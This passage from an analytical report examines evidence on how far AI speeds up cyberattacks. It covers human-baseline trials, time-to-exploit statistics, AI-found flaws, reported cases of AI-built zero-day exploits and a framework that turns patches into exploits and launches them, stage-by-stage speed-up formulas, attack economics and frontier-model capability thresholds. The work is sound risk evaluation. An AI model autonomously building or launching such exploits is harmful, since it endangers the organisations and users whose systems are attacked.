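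Some of RAND's technical participants had a security background, but the trial was about attackers below expert level. The evidence on experts is mostly their own estimates, such as Adam Kues's opinion on the WordPress exploit. A trial with professional exploit developers would have to account for differences in output between developers as large as those within BUSBY. It could have each developer build several exploits, some randomly assigned to be built with AI, and compare each person's results with and without it.

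Such a trial would need more exploits to detect a smaller speed-up. BUSBY's development times varied so much that detecting a doubling of speed would take more than 60 exploits in each group, while detecting a tenfold speed-up would take about six. At BUSBY's mean of around 40 calendar days per exploit, developing six without AI would cost roughly $140,000 in labour, much less than OpenAI spent on computing for its Linux search. A developer could therefore afford to test whether AI makes professionals ten times faster.

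### Running out of tests

RAND's harder chains were too difficult for people using 2025 chatbots and too easy for the agents of April 2026, so they never gave a useful measurement of uplift. Other tasks are also going from too hard to too easy. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require ten years of experience. AISI also cites a set of hard tasks from Irregular on which the success rate rose from near zero to about 60 percent.

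If a model passes every part of a test, the result shows only the minimum it can do. The test can't show whether the next model is better or provide a doubling time. AISI said in May that it was building harder ranges. On 1 December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced that two models had solved the hardest of them, a range called Zero Energy with no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that one of the two broke into the hardened network on every run. Because Zero Energy has no planted flaw, it avoids a common objection to the earlier puzzles, that their designers had left a weakness for the models to find.

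Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, who can notice and respond to attacks. They point out that AI may also help defenders, an effect that attack-only tests don't measure. Tests with defenders cost far more to build, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. Skilled people would also have to attack the same network with the same defenders in place, or the model's score would again have no human baseline.

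## Checking the results against real attacks

If AI can turn a patch into an exploit within hours, attacks on newly patched flaws should be starting sooner. This should show up in time-to-exploit, the number of days from disclosure to the first known attack. But the figures cited in 2026 range from minus 7 days to 80 days, and both extremes come from companies that track real attacks.

### One set of attacks, many answers

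A time-to-exploit figure depends on when the count starts, when it ends and which flaws are in the sample. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, counts from the release of the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. VulnCheck counts from the day a flaw is published in CVE, the official catalogue of vulnerabilities. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counts until the US government lists the flaw as exploited, which may be some time after the first attack.

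In the invented example below, day 0 is the day the makers published the flaw and its patch.

| Flaw | Published | First public exploit code | First known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | This year | Day 2 | Day −120 |
| B | This year | Day 5 | Day −20 |
| C | This year | Day 1 | Day −3 |
| D | This year | Day 1 | Day 4 |
| E | This year | Day 3 | Day 17 |
| F | This year | Day 10 | Day 80 |
| Three others | This year | Days 0, 1 and 2 | None |
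| Five older flaws | Earlier years | Not counted | Days 200, 400, 700, 1,200 and 1,900, all this year |

These attacks support at least eight different answers.

| Measure | Flaws included | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, zero-days included | A–F | −7 |
| The same mean, calculated before the attack on F | A–E | −24 |
| Median, zero-days included | A–F | 0.5 |
| Mean, n-days only | D–F | 34 |
| Median, n-days only | D–F | 17 |
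| Median of all flaws first attacked this year | A–F and the five older flaws | 80 |
| Mean of all flaws first attacked this year | A–F and the five older flaws | 396 |
| Median time to public exploit code | All nine published this year | 2 |

The mean of −7 depends almost entirely on flaw A, where an attack went unnoticed for four months. Three of the six flaws had a patch before anyone attacked them. If investigators had missed the early traces and dated the first attack on A to day 0, the mean would be 13. If defenders had noticed the attacks on A after ten days and released a patch at once, it would be about 11.

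As Flaw F shows, an early calculation misses slow attacks on recent flaws, so attacks on the latest year's flaws tend to look faster than they will after a few more months of records.

The two-day figure measures how fast people publish exploit code, some of which nobody uses. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws published in 2025. Much of the growth in exploits came from AI-generated code, including code that didn't work. In the same year, VulnCheck recorded first attacks on only 884 flaws, counting both new and older ones.

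A better way to judge whether AI speeds up the step from patch to exploit would be to follow every flaw published in a given period for the same length of time, leave out those already under attack, and report the share that attackers exploit within a set time, such as 31 days. In the example, that share is two of six. The Kaplan–Meier method described earlier can estimate the same share when some flaws have been followed for longer than others. None of the main published series works this way.

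### Mandiant's falling average

The table combines figures from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks* and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| Period | Mean time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| Early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
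| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

AI can't explain most of this fall. The mean dropped by 58 days up to 2023, when, according to AISI, models could do only apprentice-level cyber tasks. It has dropped by another 12 days since.

Part of the fall comes from the mix of flaws, because a larger share of zero-days lowers the mean even if nobody works any faster. Of the 138 attacked flaws from 2023 that Mandiant studied, 97 were zero-days and 41 were n-days. The zero-day share was 70 percent, up from about 62 percent in the previous two years. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* points out that some of that increase may also reflect better detection of attacks.

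The five-day mean also leaves out the slowest attacks. According to prog.world, Mandiant removed 15 flaws with unusually long delays, and including them would have raised the mean to 47 days. The two means can't both be based on the full set of 138 flaws, because the 15 slow ones would then have averaged more than a year each, and only two flaws took longer than six months. The five-day mean therefore seems to come from a smaller group. The drop from 32 days to 5 is meaningful only if Mandiant treated slow cases the same way in earlier years.

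The n-day figures give firmer evidence that attackers sped up before AI could help much. Of the 41 n-days from 2023, attackers exploited 12 percent within a day of disclosure, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. In earlier years, according to CPO Magazine, at least a quarter of exploited flaws went more than six months before anyone was seen using them.

The figure of −7 days was published in 2026 but describes attacks from January to December 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes it to mean that attackers routinely get in before a patch exists. That was true of the three flaws Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025, which were all zero-days. A negative mean is not enough to show that it is true of attacked flaws in general, as flaw A illustrates. Attackers also did not use many more zero-days than before. Google Cloud counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024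 and 90 in 2025. Mandiant judges in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that AI made attackers more productive in 2025 but was not yet directly causing breaches.

### VulnCheck's 80 days

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws whose first known attack came to light in the first half of 2026. The median time from CVE publication to attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. This median covers only flaws that attackers have used, and VulnCheck recorded just 1.4 newly attacked flaws for every 100 newly published ones. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, misread the median as meaning that half of all flaws now come under attack within 80 days.

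VulnCheck also counts the attacked flaws by age, which shows where the median's fall came from.

| First known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The fall in the median has little to do with very fast attacks. Flaws attacked by day 31 made up 38 percent of the total in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. Even if attackers had needed one hour instead of days or weeks for every flaw in the second row, the median would still have been 80 days. The median fell because flaws between a month and a year old partly replaced flaws more than a year old. One possible reason is that there were more young flaws to attack. New CVE entries rose 45 percent from the previous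 half-year, while newly attacked flaws rose 10 percent.

The second row is more relevant to AI. Attackers exploited 80 flaws between one and 31 days after publication in all of 2025 and 75 in half of 2026, so the rate nearly doubled. Building exploits from patches faster would have this effect. But the rate in the first row fell, and the combined rate grew by only 14 percent, about as much as the rate for attacked flaws overall. Some flaws may have moved from the first row to the second just because they got a CVE entry sooner. VulnCheck now issues entries to make flaws visible to defenders, and it issued 34 of the 495.

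VulnCheck emphasises that early attacks held steady. It grouped flaws by the half-year in which they were published and found that roughly 200 from the first half of 2026 were attacked within 31 days, in line with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. On these numbers, the chance that a new flaw would be attacked in its first month fell from about 0.8 to 0.6 percent, because many more flaws were published. Attackers seem to have already had as many flaws to exploit as they wanted.

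### Google's count and the rise in n-days

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports a clearer increase, using a narrower sample and two more months of data. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, the group counted 141 flaws disclosed and attacked in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's totals are much higher because they include older flaws and draw on 79 sources of attack reports. Content management systems, the programs that run websites, account for a third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, many of them in WordPress plugins.

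*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the average number of attacked flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, and zero-days from eight to 11. N-days therefore nearly tripled, from 2.5 a month to seven. The 2026 figure will probably rise further, because attackers had had little time to use flaws disclosed in July and August.

Google attributes the growth to quick use of n-days rather than a flood of zero-days. On these averages, n-days account for 60 percent of the growth, so zero-days also contributed substantially. At least half of the zero-day growth came from August alone, when the count jumped to 22. Without August, the 2026 average would be between nine and ten zero-days a month. Zero-days often come in batches, because one attack may need several, so a single month is weak evidence of a trend. August is also too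 late to appear in VulnCheck's half-year data.

Google's researchers write that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of discovery and exploitation, but they are less certain about what caused the n-day growth. They say attackers may be finding it easier to use AI to analyse patches and published exploit code than to discover new zero-days. The counts can't show whether this explanation is right, because they record when an attack happened but not how anyone built the exploit.

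### Why attackers use so few AI-found flaws

VulnCheck found 1,061 published flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. Of Project Glasswing's 23,019 findings, 126 had become CVE entries by the time of VulnCheck's report, and attackers had exploited one of those. VulnCheck concludes that attackers are about as likely to exploit AI-found flaws as any others, and that the evidence so far doesn't justify the publicity.

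The match between 1.3 percent and VulnCheck's overall 1.4 percent is partly a coincidence, because the two percentages measure different things. VulnCheck's figure divides all newly attacked flaws, including some more than four years old, by the number of flaws published in that half-year. A fairer comparison would count only attacks on new flaws. The ratio implies that about 35,000 flaws were published in that period, and the age table implies that attackers had used between 200 and 350 of them, or 0.6 to 1 percent. AI-found flaws may therefore come under attack slightly more often than other new flaws. But with only 14 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent, so there may equally be no difference. Some of the 1,061 AI-found flaws may also have been public for longer than six months.

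One attack among Glasswing's 126 entries is an even weaker basis for estimating a rate, with an interval from almost zero to about 4 percent. Dividing by all 23,019 findings would be a mistake, because attackers can't look up the unpublished ones.

We should expect a low rate even if AI finds dangerous flaws. Most flaws never attract an attack. Even among flaws disclosed in 2023 that had a public exploit or proof of concept, 72 percent had no known attack, according to Help Net Security. Attackers also have other ways to break in. Among the 2025 break-ins whose starting point Mandiant could identify, 32 percent began with an exploit, and the rest began with methods such as fraudulent phone calls and stolen passwords.

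Severity may explain why the rates are so similar. Google found that 50 percent of likely AI-found flaws let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. It rated 58 percent of the likely AI-found flaws as medium risk, compared with 28 percent of the others. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers pointing their agents at important software. But only about 3 percent of the flaws in each group were rated above medium risk. If attackers mostly want those flaws, the AI-found group doesn't offer them a larger share.

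Attackers quickly exploit AI-found flaws that are attractive to them. An agent from Hacktron AI independently found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let anyone run commands on the system without logging in. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more were within seven. Google's account of the case doesn't indicate that the attackers needed AI to exploit the flaw once it was disclosed.

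The 1,061 flaws also come almost entirely from people who report what they find. A criminal who discovers a flaw with AI doesn't ask for credit, and if investigators later catch the attack, the CVE entry will credit the investigators or the software's makers. The 1.3 percent therefore measures what happens to defenders' discoveries, and doesn't show how many flaws attackers have found with AI and kept to themselves. Google likewise says that public data undercounts AI-found flaws, and calls attacks on those flaws an early indicator rather than an established trend.

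### Attacks that used AI

Unlike the counts, individual cases can show that an attacker used AI. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case of an attacker having a zero-day exploit that the company believed AI had helped to develop. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), a criminal group wrote the exploit in Python to attack a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password.

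The group planned to use the exploit on a large scale. Google alerted the tool's makers, who released a patch, and thinks it may have prevented the attack. The criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably also hindered them. Google did not identify the AI model but doubted that it was its own Gemini, according to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026).

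This case confirms that criminals can build a working zero-day exploit with AI's help. It is weaker evidence that AI made them faster or more skilled. Attackers can generally skip a login check without defeating the memory defences that make browser exploits slow to build, and people found flaws that allow this long before AI. To judge how much AI helped, we would need to know how long the group worked and what its members could do without it.

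A case from November comes closer to what the laboratory tests measured. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an AI framework that did this without any human involvement. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) adds that the framework also launched the exploits itself. An open-weight model had already built exploits from Firefox fixes in tests, but the November case shows that somebody has now used this ability in real attacks. Comparing the framework with the tests would require knowing how many patches it tried, how many it failed on and how long each one took.

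The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the same month that AI-assisted attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not novel. This fits the growth in n-days, because an attacker who wants to reach many unpatched machines doesn't need a new technique. Novelty is therefore a poor test of whether AI has made attackers more dangerous.

### How much of the change is due to AI

The strongest case for an AI effect rests on three kinds of evidence that all concern the period soon after a flaw is disclosed. Controlled tests show that models can build exploits from patches, Google has found a framework that does so in practice, and both Google's count and the second row of VulnCheck's table show more attacks in that period. AI probably contributed to that increase, but how much is much less certain.

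Other causes also contributed in the same months. Disclosures doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, which gave attackers more patches to choose from. AI caused part of that increase too, but by helping defenders find flaws rather than by helping attackers build exploits. Attacks were also already increasing. Rapid7 counted 71 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2024 and 146 in 2025, and Mandiant says 2025 was not yet a year of AI-caused breaches. An increase of that size in 2026 would therefore not by itself be evidence that AI was responsible.

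Fast attacks on easy flaws are especially hard to attribute to AI. In 2023 attackers began using a flaw in a WordPress payments plugin the day after someone published an exploit. They took almost three months after publication to begin using one in Fortinet's network devices, although both flaws had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The Fortinet flaw was a heap overflow on systems with several mitigations, so turning the public code into a practical attack took far more work. AI could therefore speed up the second kind of attack much more than the first. If AI is removing the difficulty of building exploits, the delay for hard flaws should shrink towards the delay for easy ones. Separate time-to-exploit figures for easy and hard flaws would test this much better than one average for all flaws.

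All of these series also count each flaw once, at its first known attack. If an attacker uses AI to hit a thousand organisations with a known flaw instead of ten, the median, the mean and the number of attacked flaws don't change. The BeyondTrust case suggests a way to measure some of this, because Google recorded when the first group started and how many groups had joined in after a week. If AI is spreading the ability to build exploits, the time between the first group's attack and the sixth's should shrink, even for flaws that a skilled team would always have exploited within days.

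## Working out which stages AI speeds up and by how much overall

Counts of real attacks can't show which part of an attacker's work has become faster. To estimate the overall effect of AI, an evaluator has to go back to the stages and add up the time each one takes. If stage i takes time tᵢ without AI, and AI makes it sᵢ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = Σ tᵢ / Σ (tᵢ / sᵢ)

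The stages that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. In an invented example, finding a flaw takes 60 days and AI makes it 20 times faster, building the exploit takes 22 days and AI makes it 10 times faster, and other work, such as delivery, still takes 25 days. The total falls from 107 days to about 30 (3 + 2.2 + 25), a 3.5-fold gain that is far below the speed-up in either of the first two stages.

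The table changes only the amount of other work.

| Other work, unchanged by AI | Total without AI | Total with AI | Overall speed-up | Other work as a share of the new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 82 days | 5.2 days | 15.8 | 0% |
| 5 days | 87 days | 10.2 days | 8.5 | 49% |
| 25 days | 107 days | 30.2 days | 3.5 | 83% |
| 50 days | 132 days | 55.2 days | 2.4 | 91% |
| 100 days | 182 days | 105.2 days | 1.7 | 95% |

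Other work takes 25 of the original 107 days, so the overall speedup can't exceed 107/25, or 4.3 times, however fast AI finds and exploits flaws. Making both of those stages ten times faster again would raise the speedup only from 3.5 to 4.2 times. Halving the other work instead would raise it to 6 times.

The speed-up for a stage also has to include the cases where AI fails. If AI does half of the exploit-building ten times faster and people do the other half at the old speed, the whole stage speeds up by 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times. If an AI system instantly built all but the 12 slowest of BUSBY's exploits, the total development time would only halve.

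### The stages with the least data

Reliability, testing without the real target, delivery and maintenance all belong to the "other work", and hardly anyone has measured how AI affects them.

Heelan's experiment in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* gives some evidence about reliability. Heelan gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and asked for exploits under six sets of conditions. The agents built more than 40 distinct exploits and solved most of the challenges in under an hour. Some conditions barred them from relying on fixed memory positions or a known starting state, which is a common reason exploits work on one machine and fail on another. However, the count doesn't show how often each exploit works, and QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the equivalent part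 of Chrome or Firefox. Still, a machine can do most reliability testing without supervision.

Testing is much harder when the developer can't copy the target. Heelan separates problems that an agent can solve offline from those it has to solve on the real system, where one wrong action may get it caught and end the operation. Breaking in, moving through a network, staying there and stealing data all have to happen at least partly on the real system. Suppose each try has a 5 percent chance of success. Offline, 100 independent tries give a 99 percent chance of at least one success. On a live system, each try may also have a chance d of alerting defenders who then lock the attacker out. If p is the chance of success per try, the chance of ever succeeding is

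p / (p + d)

If each try has a 5 percent chance of working and a 5 percent chance of being noticed, the attacker has at most about a 50 percent chance of succeeding before being noticed, no matter how many tries they can make. AI then helps only if it makes each try more likely to work or less likely to be noticed. This limit matters most for attacks on a chosen target, because an attacker who will accept any victim can move on to the next one.

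Heelan says he can only speculate about how well models do this live work, but he suggests watching whether companies successfully sell AI agents that keep large computer systems running. Engineers who do that job face a similar problem, since one bad command can destroy a database. If the agents succeed, the same models can probably also operate inside a victim's network. In January 2026, he knew of no company that had fully automated the engineers' job.

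For delivery, there is at least an expert estimate. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, asked ten security experts at Google what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. The average for delivery was $15,800, or about eight working days at an assumed salary of $500,000. This covers effort but not the time a message sits unread, which a faster model wouldn't shorten.

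Nobody seems to have timed exploit maintenance, with or without AI. It should suit AI better than delivery does, because the developer can usually download each new release and check automatically whether the exploit still works. But there may soon be more maintenance to do, because each extra flaw that firms fix may break an exploit. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied the large US firms that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access, they more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

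| Stage | Evidence that AI speeds it up | Strength | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Models can rank a program's files by how promising they look | Weak | Any timed comparison with people |
| Search | AI found planted flaws that a fuzzer missed, and hundreds of flaws in the Linux kernel | Strong that it helps, weak on how much | Experts searching the same code for the same time |
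| Diagnosis | Tools confirm memory errors automatically, but models overrate severity | Moderate | Human times for the same reports |
| Exploit-building | *ExploitGym* gives times and costs that include failures | Strong for AI's own speed, weak for the ratio to people | Professionals doing the same tasks |
| Reliability | Agents built QuickJS exploits that could not rely on fixed memory positions | Weak | Success rates over many runs and machines |
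| Testing without the real target | None directly | None | Tests that hide the target's exact set-up until the end |
| Delivery | Google found a framework that launched its own exploits | Weak | Times, failure rates and active defenders |
| Maintenance | None | None | Time to repair an exploit after an update |

An evaluator could therefore put rough speed-ups for searching and building into the formula, but would have to guess the rest. The unchanged work largely determines the overall speed-up, so reporting a range for that work is more honest than reporting a single overall figure.

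### One exploit or many

The formula gives the time needed to produce one exploit. That time includes waiting, during which the attacker can work on other exploits, so the formula doesn't give the number an attacker can produce in a year.

Suppose in the invented example a person works for five of the 25 other days and waits for the remaining 20. Without AI, each exploit takes 87 days of work, so one person completes three in a year of 261 working days. If AI does all the searching and building unattended, each exploit takes five days of the person's time, and they can complete 52 a year. Each exploit arrives 3.5 times sooner, but yearly output rises 17-fold.

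Those 52 exploits would need about 270 days of machine time, which two agents could easily supply. A hundred more agents would not increase the number of exploits until AI also took over the person's five days. Human attention therefore limits volume in this example, although the bottleneck for speed is waiting.

Ciocarlie and colleagues point out that building and checking an agent is a one-time investment, after which anyone can run many copies at little extra cost. Heelan expects the number of tokens a group can buy, rather than the number of hackers it employs, to limit how many exploits it develops. In his experiment, a full-length run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest task took GPT-5.2 just over three hours. Running more copies could not have produced that exploit faster than the quickest successful run, but the extra copies could have been exploiting other flaws in the meantime.

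Later stages of an attack are also becoming cheap to attempt. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a full attempt at a simulated multi-step attack cost about £65 in early 2026, and the best model completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model from 18 months earlier. A hundred attempts would cost £6,500, although the simulation has no penalty for getting caught.

Parallel search helps most when an attacker has many programs to choose from. Within one program, each additional flaw takes far more machines than the last, as Böhme and Falk found with fuzzers. If the machines were spread over a thousand programs that nobody has searched, doubling the number of machines would roughly double the number of flaws found.

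### Why cheaper exploits endanger little-used software

Most of the cost of an exploit is fixed, because the developer has to understand the program, find a flaw and build something that works whether the program has a thousand users or ten million. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe a criminal's return as

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

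A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier, so criminals who want money concentrate on popular software. An exploit breaks even when the number of victims equals its fixed cost divided by the profit per victim. At a profit of $1 per victim, an exploit that costs $30,000, close to Ablon and Bogart's labour estimate, breaks even at 30,000 victims, and one that costs $300 breaks even at 300.

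The 2025 paper tested the argument on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code for a total of $270 and reported flaws in 54 of the extensions. The researchers confirmed 19, three of them serious. Computing therefore cost $90 per serious flaw, but people also had to check all 54 reports. If each check took an hour, paid at Ablon and Bogart's daily rate, the cost would rise to about $1,900 per serious flaw, or at least $1.90 per user. Carlini and colleagues judged such attacks still too expensive, and the model couldn't reliably demonstrate the exploits itself. Later models can do much more of the work of checking flaws and building exploits, so the total should now be closer to the cost of computing alone.

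Little-used software also tends to stay unrepaired. Only one of the extension developers replied to the researchers' reports and released a fix. A flaw in such software may be worth little to an attacker per day but remain usable for years.

AI could also raise the profit per victim. In half a million emails from the energy company Enron, language models found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional scanning tool. The models cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the tool. If a model can work out what each victim would pay most to protect, attackers need fewer victims to make money.

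Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attackers don't need a high success rate. If an attempt costs $10 and a success brings in $5,000, one success in 500 attempts covers the cost. A low success rate is workable when attackers target strangers' neglected software, where a failure costs only the computing. It is less workable when a failed attempt alerts defenders who then warn everyone else.

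There is no direct evidence yet that criminals have moved to rarer software for this reason, but legitimate researchers have made a similar move. Mosk found that after Glasswing began, outside researchers who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. They moved because they had lost their advantage in the code that the strongest model was searching.

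### Finding the expensive parts of an attack

The fixed-cost argument covers finding flaws and building exploits, but an attack also takes other work. Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, set out a way to find where AI might reduce that work, which they compare to measuring inflation with a basket of goods. They first drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to collect typical attacks, which they grouped into seven types. Then they looked for bottlenecks, which they define as phases that take at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources. The last two steps are to test models on those phases and to combine the results into a score for how much AI reduces the resources an attack takes.

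The middle column below shows the average shares from expert estimates for the 13 attacks. The right-hand column shows what would happen if AI made weaponisation ten times cheaper and changed nothing else.

| Phase | Share of resources without AI | Share if weaponisation costs a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 19% | 28% |
| Weaponisation (preparing exploits and malware) | 36% | 5% |
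| Delivery | 8% | 12% |
| Exploitation (running the exploit on the target) | 10% | 14% |
| Installation (placing lasting software there) | 3% | 5% |
| Command and control (communicating with that software) | 6% | 9% |
| Actions on objectives (stealing data or doing damage) | 18% | 26% |

On these averages, the whole attack would become only 1.5 times cheaper, or 1.6 times cheaper if weaponisation were free. Delivery would rise from 8 to 12 percent of the total cost and become a bottleneck by the 10 percent rule, while weaponisation would stop being one. An evaluator who didn't update the list of bottlenecks would soon be testing the wrong phases.

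The shares are rough. The experts worked from detailed descriptions of what the attackers had done, so their estimates leave out most dead ends. A single attack can also change an average substantially. Without the 2020 SolarWinds attack, the share for actions on objectives falls from 18 to 11 percent.

### From cheaper steps to expected harm

Murray and colleagues also estimate harm. For each of nine attack scenarios, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. They calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step, because every step has to work.

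The step that most limits the overall chance of success can differ from the step that takes the most time, because probabilities multiply while times add. Suppose three steps succeed 90, 90 and 20 percent of the time, for an overall chance of 16 percent. Making either of the first two certain to succeed raises the overall chance only to 18 percent, while making the third certain raises it to 81 percent. Yet the third step might take only an hour and add little to the total time.

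By these estimates, the AI systems of October 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs, which doesn't require a software flaw. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others it made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

The numbers are much less reliable than the structure. Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by simulating five experts. In the ransomware scenario, which had both kinds of estimate, the model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower than the human experts'. Its ranges also tended to be narrower than those in the baseline data, which partly explains why estimated harm fell in two scenarios. Murray and colleagues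 advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and they don't model how defenders would respond.

### When attackers don't need a new flaw

Speeding up the discovery and exploitation of new flaws may matter little if attackers rarely need them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that attackers use whichever route is cheapest, and that known flaws, stolen passwords and deception often cost less than a custom exploit. It cites Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 20 percent of breaches began with an exploit, 22 percent with misused credentials and 16 percent with phishing. If AI made breaches that begin with an exploit ten times as common and left the rest unchanged, there would be 2.8 times as many breaches in total. If attackers switched from phishing to exploits instead, the total might not rise.

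Attack data also partly support the objection. Only 1.3 percent of published AI-found flaws have been attacked. In Mosk's study, the participating firms disclosed more than twice as many flaws, but the number that attackers exploited didn't change. The share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 percent. Much of that fall comes from dividing the same number of exploited flaws by more than twice as many disclosed ones. Mosk interprets the result as defenders finding flaws before attackers do. That is plausible, but an unchanged number of exploited flaws doesn't show that any attack was prevented.

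The objection weakens the DeepMind cost shares more than it weakens the risk model. Rodriguez and colleagues chose attacks with exceptionally high impact, such as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, so a typical break-in probably involves less weaponisation. Murray and colleagues include scenarios that start with phishing or bought passwords, but they estimate each scenario separately, so the model doesn't account for attackers switching to a route that becomes cheaper.

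A formula from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, shows when a second route matters. If an attacker can get in by phishing or through a software flaw, and the two chances are independent, the chance of getting in is

p = 1 − (1 − p_phish)(1 − p_flaw)

Suppose AI raises an attacker's chance of getting in through a flaw from 10 to 50 percent. The overall chance of getting in, by phishing or through the flaw, rises from 64 to 80 percent at an organisation where phishing works 60 percent of the time, an increase of a quarter. It rises from about 15 to 53 percent, or 3.6-fold, at one where phishing works 5 percent of the time. Better exploits therefore matter most for targets that have already closed the easy routes, which are often those whose failure would do the most harm.

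The objection is also about new flaws, but much of AI's effect may come from flaws that are already published. An attacker who starts from a published flaw skips the search but still has to build an exploit. Anterola and colleagues note that Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in building exploits, while its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was less clear. The speed gain for one such attack is modest, at 1.7-fold in the invented example, where removing the search leaves 47 days of work and AI cuts that to 27. The gain in volume can be much larger, because one person can have agents build exploits for many published flaws at once.

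Today's mix of break-in routes reflects how much effort each route took when the attacks happened. If the effort needed to exploit flaws falls faster than the effort needed for phishing, the share of break-ins that begin with an exploit should rise. In Mandiant's investigations, that share was 33 percent in the 2025 report and 32 percent in the 2026 report. Both reports cover attacks from before the AI models released in 2026.

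## Writing capability thresholds from the baselines

An AI company has to rely on tests to decide whether to release a model, because it can't wait for break-in statistics to change. The large developers have committed to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry group, says that every member firm has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It also says that setting and testing the thresholds can be hard. Much of the difficulty is that words like "uplift" and "bottleneck" mean little without a baseline.

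### The thresholds in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It reaches Critical if it can either build working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, with tools but no human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development as well. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it still used these definitions when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

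The cyber thresholds have no stated baseline. An "existing" bottleneck could be one that attackers faced in 2021 or one they face today, when they already have last year's models. The biology threshold in the same framework avoids this problem by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI could also borrow a definition of "bottleneck" from Rodriguez and colleagues, who counted any phase that takes at least 10 percent of an attack's resources. The Critical threshold depends less on a comparison with people, but evaluators still have to decide which systems are hardened and how many count as "many".

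Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one cyber threshold, based on uplift relative to a world without generative AI, a baseline given in a footnote. This is the clearest baseline among these cyber thresholds, but the framework doesn't specify how much uplift is "sufficient". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

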